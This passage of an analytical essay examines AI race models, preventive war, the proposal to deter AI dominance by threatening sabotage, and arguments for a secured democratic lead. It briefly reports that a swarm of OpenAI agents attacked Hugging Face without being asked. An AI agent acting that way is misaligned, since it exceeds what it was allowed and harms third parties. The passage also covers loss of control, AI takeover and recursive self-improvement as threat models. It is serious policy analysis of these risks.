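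Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is low, but it can become more dangerous when decisiveness is high, if enmity is also high and capabilities vary widely enough. In one simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a $\mu$ of 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when $m$ reaches 6. Above that point, the added risk from disclosure may be small. For a perfectly decisive race with the same two values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent whether information is private or public. States that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

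Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how confident people are about what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one. By that test, a company that needs only more chips to build its next model is in a more decisive race than one that still needs a new idea. Publishing capabilities would then be safest early in a race, when it also reveals the least about who will win.

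Beliefs about $m$ matter too. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that excitement about language models might make states behave as if the race were nearly over when it was not. The warning is weaker if progress really is fast, but it is a reason to hold developers responsible if they exaggerate their progress.

Their historical examples are weaker than the mathematics. They argue that the United States rushed to build missiles in the late 1950s because it believed it was far behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States went on to build about 1,000 missiles after its satellites had shown that there was no missile gap, so mistaken beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. Sputnik fits the model better, because the launch showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower then gave new priority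 to an American satellite project he had been content to run slowly. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons and never set off a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and most concern how fast states built things, whereas the model is about accidents.

Two extensions of the model make the outlook worse. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. The first extension lets the loser cause one too, since a laboratory that is behind may also run dangerous tests. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because it gets only part of their benefit. The second extension lets states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to mind less, by analogy with their greater tolerance of casualties in war. A democracy then also takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

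### Publishing methods

Revealing a test score changes no one's capability, at least in these models, but publishing algorithms changes rivals' capabilities. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the main remaining differences will be in computing power and data, so the last stages of the race will probably be closer. In the first model, a closer race means a smaller lead, $\Delta$. If the teams know each other's capabilities, as in the worked example, cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the risk from 50 to 83 per cent. A team that knows only its own capability cannot adjust its safety to the size of the lead.

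Open methods would also let more teams compete. If capabilities are public, enmity is 0.6 and $\mu$ is 3, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 19 per cent for two teams and 39 per cent for five.

Bostrom gives two practical reasons why a narrow lead is dangerous. Developers may be able to finish an AI's controls only after they have built the rest of it. If the controls took six more months and a rival was three months behind, a leader that waited for them would fall behind. Safety measures might also make an AI less capable, or perhaps a hundred times slower, and a leader could accept this only if it was well ahead. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards.

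But a close race also makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Whether openness would spread power depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, influence will go to those who already have wealth or state power, including authoritarian states with plenty of chips. If chips are abundant and only one idea is missing, open research might let a small group add it and overtake everyone.

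Early publication may do less harm, since methods released long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could publish openly at first and stop later. But Bostrom points out that a developer who keeps this option has not credibly promised to share the benefits of AI, and such a promise is one of the best ways to lower enmity.

He is less certain about publishing capabilities. It would help societies prepare, but it would also show a government when and where to intervene if it wanted to take over the leading project. That might be reassuring if the government were accountable, but a leader turning authoritarian would learn which company to seize.

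### Uncertainty and preventive attack

A state that fears losing a race can also attack the state that is winning it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how uncertainty makes this more likely. Suppose a state is deciding whether to start a weapons programme that would greatly increase its power. If its rival can see the decision at once, the rival can threaten to attack before the programme produces anything. A state that believes the threat has no reason to start the programme, so the model predicts peace when the decision to arm is perfectly transparent.

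A state that can hide its decision to arm may hope to finish the weapon before anyone responds. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Bas and Coe (2012) note in *Arms Diffusion and War* that neither side in such models can settle on a predictable policy. If the rival never attacked on suspicion, arming in secret would be safe, and if nobody ever armed in secret, there would be no reason to attack. Each side therefore varies what it does, and some attacks will fall on states that have built nothing. The 2003 invasion of Iraq partly fits this pattern.

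Bas and Coe model a different kind of uncertainty, in which everyone knows that the programme exists but nobody knows when it will succeed. Two states repeatedly divide some benefit between them, and either can go to war instead of accepting an offer. In each round, a state without the new weapon has some chance of obtaining it. Once it does, it can demand more, and it cannot credibly promise beforehand that it won't. War becomes more likely when a shift in power is likely and would be large and lasting. If a rival's new weapon would cut a state's chance of winning a war by 40 percentage points, a 5 per cent chance that the rival gets it next year is an expected loss of two points. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 20 points, and attacking now may look much more attractive.

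Bas and Coe use this to explain why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb, although in June 1946 he wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping "one on Stalin". They argue that he refrained partly because the Americans expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did. Other historians emphasise that the United States was unprepared for such a war or had moral objections to it. If Bas and Coe are right, a mistaken estimate helped to keep the peace, and accurate news of Soviet progress in 1948 might have strengthened the case for an attack.

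The side that already has a weapon may also attack to keep its monopoly. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Maori tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe interpret the first of these wars as preventive, since the next European ship might have armed the other side. A state with a temporary lead in AI could reason the same way.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add a state that can observe its rival's programme only imperfectly. If there is no agreement to stop the programme, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. It waits because war is destructive and the programme may never get that far. But it can wait too long and be surprised by a finished weapon, or misread the signs and fight an unnecessary war. Bas and Coe prove that, in the model, no war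 occurs after the rival has the weapon, because the two sides then reach a bargain that reflects the rival's new strength. The danger of attack is therefore greatest shortly before the rival succeeds.

Better information would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would not always prevent war. An observer can wait if it learns that a rival is years from success, but it has the most reason to attack if it learns that the rival is weeks away. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* similarly concludes from the 2016 model that better intelligence can have counterintuitive effects, and that a policy meant to discourage some potential nuclear states may encourage others.

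In a separate theory of non-proliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success. The later deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early deal and keep working. If a state proved that its programme was nearly finished, others could therefore either attack it or make it a better offer.

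In AI, states are likely to be more uncertain about a rival's progress than about whether it is investing. Governments and companies invest in AI openly, so a rival cannot deter them from starting, but it may have little idea how far they have got. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a first nuclear test, so it is hard to tell when success is imminent. A preventive war against a country that already has nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous than the attacks in models of technology races. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage instead of war, would still require states to judge one another's progress.

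Hostility also affects how a known laggard behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. So between bitter enemies, a laggard may not give up when it sees how far behind it is.

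### A winner who wins safely

Both race models include only one kind of failure, an AI disaster that affects everyone. Bostrom distinguishes the control problem of making AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of getting those who hold the power to use it for the common good. A dictator who built superintelligence with perfect precautions would have solved the control problem but might be the worst case of the political one. In both models, his victory would be a success with no risk. One participant in *AI arms race* noticed this when applying the model to superweapons, where a safe win would mean that "you get to rule the world" and everyone else becomes a second-class citizen of a peaceful empire.

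The models include the fear of domination only through enmity, $\eta$. The more a state expects to suffer under a victorious rival, the higher its $\eta$ and the less safety it chooses. Openness about goals could therefore lower enmity if a developer's plans were attractive to others, or raise it if they revealed an intention to rule. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but people who expected permanent tyranny might well have that preference.

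A small change to the arithmetic shows how much this omission can matter. Let $q$ be the probability that a winner whose AI works uses it to seize power. The chance of avoiding both a disaster and a seizure of power is then $s(1-q)$. With an enmity of 0.6, an authoritarian leader whose lead is 0.6 can choose complete safety, but if $q$ is 0.9, the chance of a good outcome is only 10 per cent. A more trustworthy leader with a lead of 0.1 and a $q$ of 0.1 would give a 15 per cent chance, despite an 83 per cent risk of disaster. These values are invented, but they show that a policy judged only by the risk of accidents could favour the wrong winner.

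Disclosure might lower $q$ itself, by warning people who could stop the winner from abusing its power. The race models leave out this effect. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the most capable team wins regardless of what anyone knows, so information can affect only how careful that team is. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states cannot lie about their capabilities or choose what to reveal. Neither race model includes stealing a rival's work, sanctions or attacks. The models of preventive war include attacks but leave out accidents.

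All of these models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, leaving out the workers, officials and soldiers who might resist a ruler at home. They therefore miss the possibility that a disclosure could make the race between two countries more dangerous and still be the only warning one country's citizens receive.

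## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that expects to lose a technology race may try to stop anyone from winning it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that the great powers would respond to AI in this way and could use the threat as a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that discouraged both superpowers from starting a nuclear war. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

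### The threat and the measures around it

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival close to superintelligence would threaten a government's survival in one of two ways. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and develop weapons that cancelled other countries' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the government to act before the rival finishes, even if the rival promises good behaviour. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that rivals would not stand by if an American monopoly on power was imminent. MAIM would therefore restrain democracies as well as dictatorships.

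A rival that keeps control of its AI threatens other countries' survival only if it can get far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether that could happen, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that the size of the gap matters, not who crosses some line first, and that China has little to fear if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could be enough if one country achieved an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people. Anyone who doubts that automation could speed up research that much has less reason to accept MAIM's premise.

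States threatening sabotage would start by spying on a suspicious project. They could then interfere with it covertly, launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack its facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja think the means already exist. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains.

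Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep such attacks rare and limited. States would agree in advance on what each level of response means, and would build large data centres far from cities. They would avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing to seek dominance. They would also let rivals see enough of their data centres to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this idea with Open Skies. Eventually AI systems might carry out inspections without exposing a project's secrets. MAIM is meant to last only some years, until states can adopt an arrangement they can verify better.

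### A threat against acquisition

Under nuclear deterrence, a superpower that fired its warheads could expect the other to retaliate with whatever had survived, but that threat did not prevent anyone from acquiring a bomb. MAIM is meant to deter acquisition itself, so Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They complain that critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A state deciding whether to start a project will be discouraged if it expects sabotage, even if it could never prove who was responsible.

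MAIM requires each country's AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable. A data centre that nobody can find or damage is a danger because its owner can pursue dominance without fear of sabotage. During the Cold War, by contrast, submarines that nobody could find helped to keep the peace by making a first strike pointless.

States have a mixed record of stopping others from acquiring weapons. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor but drove Iraq's programme into secrecy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, cites North Korea, which gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He argues that MAIM requires common knowledge. Governments must believe that superintelligence matters, that their rivals believe it too, and that those rivals would attack and either succeed or start a total war. A government might miss the signs or choose to ignore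 them. North Korea got its bomb even though every government knew what a bomb was, and superintelligence is much harder to define or recognise.

### What rivals can see

Jason Ross Arnold finds MAIM's logic compelling but doubts that states can observe each other well enough to follow it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that MAIM's supporters rely too heavily on compute, chips and data centres. Foreign governments can count these most easily, but a new algorithm, a new model design or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much.

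His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Anyone judging DeepSeek by its chips would have underestimated it, because it developed the model with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American frontier models required. DeepSeek credited this partly to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, as did many leading American developers.

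The case is good evidence that hardware can be a misleading guide to AI capability, but it is less clear that R1 was impossible to foresee. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief* suggesting that American intelligence agencies had done only initial research on DeepSeek, so they may not have looked very hard. DeepSeek itself also revealed R1 by publishing it. A government preparing to dominate its rivals would have kept the model secret, and those rivals might have learned of it much later.

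Progress may also be too fast for observers to follow. Arnold cites Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days, which would leave no time to collect intelligence, check it and decide what to do. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests that recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the process. That may be enough time for the disruption, but governments would also have to agree on what they were seeing. American agencies argued for years about Soviet missiles, which are far easier to photograph than a training method.

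States would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and several more in Europe, many with staff at more than one site. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs fewer computers or becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that the tools do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the point at which states needed them. For now, the largest training runs need conspicuous buildings, but a small team in an ordinary office could come up with the idea that makes a run succeed.

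Finally, spying can make matters worse. An agent with enough access to judge a laboratory's progress can probably also steal its methods, which would help the spying state catch up or pull ahead. The victim cannot easily tell whether the agent came to observe or to steal. Governments that expect spies will tighten security, which makes later observations less reliable, and may also spread false information. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force to look strong, but under MAIM a state has more reason to understate its progress, because looking strong invites sabotage.

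All this is harder for a democracy watching a dictatorship than the other way round. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to the state and must assist it on request, and the Chinese government faces far fewer limits on watching its own people for foreign spies. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, which reveals a good deal about them, but they can stop whenever they or the government choose. MAIM might therefore stop an American bid for dominance more reliably than a Chinese one, which is a serious defect for anyone mainly worried about authoritarian domination.

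### False alarms and missed alarms

Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence. If the United States then sabotaged the project, China might retaliate. Or the analysts might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

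A government that fears a missed alarm much more than a false one will attack on weak evidence. A simple calculation shows how weak. Let $p$ be the probability that a suspicious project is a real bid for dominance and $r$ the probability that sabotage would stop it. Let $L$ be the loss from being dominated and $C$ the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking then looks better than waiting if

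$$prL > C$$

If a government considers domination ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and expects sabotage to work half the time, it will attack when $p$ is above 20 per cent.

Suppose there are 200 large AI projects, of which 10 are real bids for dominance. Analysts correctly identify 90 per cent of the real bids and wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They would raise 28 alarms, 9 of them true and 19 false. Each alarm has a 32 per cent chance of being right, which is enough to justify an attack under these assumptions. The government would sabotage 19 harmless projects and still miss one real bid. The numbers are invented, but false alarms will outnumber true ones whenever real bids are rare and the indicators are only fairly good.

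Waiting for better evidence would reduce these errors, but Arnold thinks each side may fear that the other will not wait. A government that expects its rival to attack on suspicion has a reason to attack first.

### The RAND critique and the reply

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published a critique for RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within days of the proposal. According to Michael Mazarr's later summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they doubted that the threat was credible because neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify a war.

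The number of targets matters less if the aim is to stop one project instead of a whole industry. Hitting a few very large sites may be enough, but only if the attacker knows which ones matter. It's also unclear how much a successful attack would achieve. Mowshowitz notes that developers presumably keep backups, and he is not sure how much a few months' delay would help. He expects sabotage to become harder as AI systems take over more of the work and the checking. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if projects could withstand everything short of missiles, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

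Rehman and colleagues also argue that a determined state might ignore the threat of sabotage, because it would lose about as much by stopping its project voluntarily as by having rivals sabotage it. Even if sabotage were 90 per cent likely, the state might as well continue for the 10 per cent chance of success. It would also have a strong reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before the attack, it might be able to prevent it.

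Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop such a state. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. Rivals could apply pressure in steps and attach their most serious threats to the riskiest methods, to give the state a reason to choose safer ones. If it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, its hostile intentions would be clear, and others could consider "sober next steps". This is a fair answer, but it means the last deterrent is a wider conflict, which the lower levels of the escalation ladder were supposed to make unnecessary.

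The two sides also disagree about whether states need an agreed threshold for sabotage. Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, lists a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for successful deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest recursion, in which AI speeds up its own development, as a red line. They add that ambiguity can also deter, since no rival has brought down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. But everyone would notice a grid failure, whereas a company could hand its research over to AI gradually and in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of recursion are arguably already visible in the use of coding agents, so a rival could disagree in good faith about whether the line had been crossed.

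Rehman and colleagues' most serious warning is that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries the dangers of poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs, and that MAIM at least gives states ways to manage them. Whether they are right depends on whether governments would attack without MAIM. If so, agreed steps and better information should make the attacks rarer and smaller. But if governments would otherwise hold back, a doctrine that treats sabotage as normal could create the danger it is meant to control.

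The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders are not close to attacking. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones, and expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer. They could be right, and governments rarely announce plans for sabotage. But if China does not currently expect an American breakthrough to end its independence, an American announcement of MAIM might persuade it that Washington expects this.

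### Alternatives proposed in 2026

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also hide, disperse and harden their AI systems so that neither could hope to gain from striking first. Mazarr thinks this comes closer to what kept the Cold War stable, which was each side's assured ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win or slow the race.

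Both ideas are more attractive if superintelligence arrives gradually. Mazarr argues that it will come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. This would reduce the temptation to launch a sudden attack. But a country might also build a decisive lead without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war, and Sytsma's model of economic competition includes such cases.

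Mazarr's plan also has a visibility problem, because he wants the United States to conceal parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each would know less about the other and have more reason to suspect the worst. Concealment would also protect a dictator's project just as it would a democracy's.

Other proposals rely on the more familiar threat of retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. The government would keep the detailed plans largely secret and publish a shorter, vaguer declaration. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure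 could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. These proposals would punish sabotage, whereas MAIM requires both sides to accept some of it. A government that threatened both to sabotage its rival's AI and to punish any sabotage of its own would in effect be demanding a monopoly on advanced AI.

### Whether disclosure steadies MAIM or marks out targets

A state would give away relatively little by publishing the locations of its data centres, because large data centres are hard to hide from satellites and foreign governments will list them as possible targets anyway. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers attacks on data centres that train and run military AI plausible, and compares these sites to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. An attacker would gain much more from knowing which sites are indispensable, how they connect and how their owners protect them, but a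 rival does not need this information to judge whether a project is dangerous.

The rival does need to know what the computers are doing. In the earlier example, if credible disclosures about their use cut the share of harmless projects under suspicion from 10 to 2 per cent, about 4 harmless projects would raise an alarm instead of 19, and about 70 per cent of alarms would be correct. Owners of harmless projects would benefit from disclosing this information because it would make an attack on them less likely.

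Voluntary disclosure would do much less to prevent missed alarms, because a government secretly seeking dominance would not volunteer the evidence. It could open its commercial data centres to visitors and do the important work elsewhere. If every harmless project disclosed its work, a refusal would look suspicious, but a regime may refuse for reasons other than cheating, as Iraq did.

Under MAIM, as in Bas and Coe's models, honest disclosure is also most dangerous for a leader close to success, because its rivals would have a reason to attack at once. If the leader reported slow progress instead, they would suspect a lie. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the leader a reason to conceal its progress when other countries most need to know about it. Disclosure could make MAIM more stable while everyone is still far from superintelligence, provided it covers the purpose of large projects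 and outsiders can check it. Closer to success, a state would probably reveal its position only if rivals offered it a better outcome than sabotage.

The threats are also partly secret, because a state that showed its rival how it could disrupt a project with a cyberattack would help the rival fix the weakness. Rendall and colleagues warn that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its systems, so both might expect to win. Transparency about data centres would not correct that mistake unless governments also revealed something about their ability to attack those centres.

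Even a well-informed system of deterrence by sabotage would mainly protect other states. Foreign powers would have little reason to risk a war over a permanent dictatorship in a country that stayed behind the frontier in AI and left them alone.

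## The case for a secured democratic lead

Some writers want democracies to gain a decisive lead in AI and guard it, whereas deterrence by sabotage would stop any country from gaining one. These writers argue that a dictatorship could steal superintelligence for a tiny fraction of what it cost to develop, so democracies should tightly secure their laboratories, keep advanced chips from authoritarian rivals and use their lead to set terms. They fear authoritarian domination as much as supporters of transparency do, but they think openness would help to bring it about.

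### Aschenbrenner's early statement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. According to course notes from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him that April after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that managed over $1.5 billion. He therefore stands to profit if investors adopt his expectations.

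In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI systems doing research would get through decades of military development in that time. Nuclear weapons might not protect the losing side, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

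He also wants a long lead for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it controlled its AI, but a country two months ahead could not. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a similar result when rivals know each other's capabilities. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful in a close race, because either side could break it and quickly reach superintelligence. He wants the United States to enforce safety rules from a position of strength and offer other countries peaceful uses of AI in return, as it did with nuclear technology.

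All this depends on keeping the lead. Another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that stolen model weights would matter most once a model could do AI research by itself, because a country far behind could then start its own intelligence explosion. It adds that algorithmic secrets need protection years earlier, since researchers discover them long before anyone trains the final model. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. At that rate, two years of secrets would help about as much as ten times the chips.

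His historical example is the decision not to publish Enrico Fermi's graphite measurement, which he says sent the German bomb project down the wrong path. German records make that doubtful, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because stolen model weights would save a rival far more work than the stolen bomb design saved the Soviet Union.

### How Amodei's position changed

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has wanted democracies to lead in AI since at least 2024, but his views on how they should use that lead and what developers should have to disclose have changed. In October 2024 he called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman 2024). He favoured transparency in domestic regulation, and Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that make developers disclose their safety procedures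 and report serious incidents. In January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, he still described transparency legislation as the right place to start.

By mid-2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI had become strategically important. He wanted independent experts to test the most powerful models and governments to be able to block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Abroad, he wanted a coalition that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Ideally, membership would be valuable enough that every country would eventually join.

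In September he went further and called for slower progress. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. His plan has three steps:

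- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A follow-up essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI self-improvement.

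Amodei therefore now sees the lead partly as time that democracies can use to work on safety. He still wants the lead to be as large as possible.

### Security against a state

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights grades security from level 1 to level 5 according to the attackers it should withstand. Aschenbrenner explains Google DeepMind's corresponding scale, which runs from 0 to 4. In RAND's numbering, level 1 means only basic precautions. A developer needs something between levels 2 and 3 to keep out well-funded terrorists or criminals, level 4 to keep out a state like North Korea, and level 5 to have even a chance against the most capable states if they make the theft a priority. In 2024 DeepMind put itself at the lowest level, although Aschenbrenner thought its security was perhaps the best in the industry.

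He expects level 5 to require data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded as well as secret military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, would regularly try to break in. Computers that serve customers would need the same protection as those used for training, because they also hold the weights. It's hard to see how a company could do this and still sell its best model over the internet.

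A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal the weights if that was its top priority, even after a crash security programme by a private company. The expert said that only something close to a government project would reduce the chance of theft to below 10 per cent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, also describes such a project as difficult to secure.

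In 2026 the companies described security goals more than achievements. Amodei wrote that developers of advanced models must protect their weights, test their own defences and work with the government against major attackers, but he did not claim that Anthropic could already keep out a determined state. In the talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force explained that the group, about 40 people from across the industry, aims to make level 5 possible for American laboratories within three years, which implies that they have not reached it.

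Stronger security would also slow research. Aschenbrenner argues that a country is better off progressing at 90 per cent of its former speed and keeping its discoveries than going at full speed and losing them all at once. His argument is persuasive if the security measures work. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security strong enough to stop a state would slow safety research a lot, which would use up some of the time the lead was supposed to provide. If China stole the weights anyway, the United States would have slowed its research for little benefit.

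### Theft, copying and chips

In the theft that Aschenbrenner describes in most detail, a Google employee named Ding pasted secret AI code into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. People became suspicious only after he started companies in China. The case shows that an ordinary insider could get past a leading company's security, but not that any state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks China downloads all American AI research every night, though he calls this his own assumption.

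Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking in, by training their own models on its answers. This is called distillation. TokenFeed reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures come from Anthropic, a competitor, and don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that American officials have made similar accusations but have so far declined to impose sanctions.

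Distillation is a serious problem for anyone who relies on locked data centres, because selling access to a model lets rivals copy its outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. These developers can copy outputs, use methods that others have proved, and read or overhear ideas. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not do this.

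The evidence for chip controls is stronger. Feith (2026) told the US Senate that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's main supplier, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's total output in 2026, measured in processing power, will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Estimates of the overall American advantage in AI compute range from about nine to one, in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), to sixteen to one, in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

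China's models are closer to America's than this difference in compute would suggest. Aschenbrenner thought chips and algorithms contributed about equally to progress, which would make their combined effect roughly tenfold a year. If China had equally good algorithms but only a ninth to a sixteenth of the compute, it would be about 11 to 14 months behind. This is a rough calculation from 2024 rates, but it is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for a China that could not follow. It fits Anthropic's claim that copying and access to American chips make up much of the difference. Chinese engineers may also be better at using scarce compute, as DeepSeek's success suggests.

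Chip controls have gaps. Smugglers bring chips into China through Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies can legally rent computers there. NDTV notes that the United States is wary of provoking China into restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. But unlike secrecy about algorithms, chip controls do not require a democracy to hide anything from its own citizens.

### How large a lead is enough

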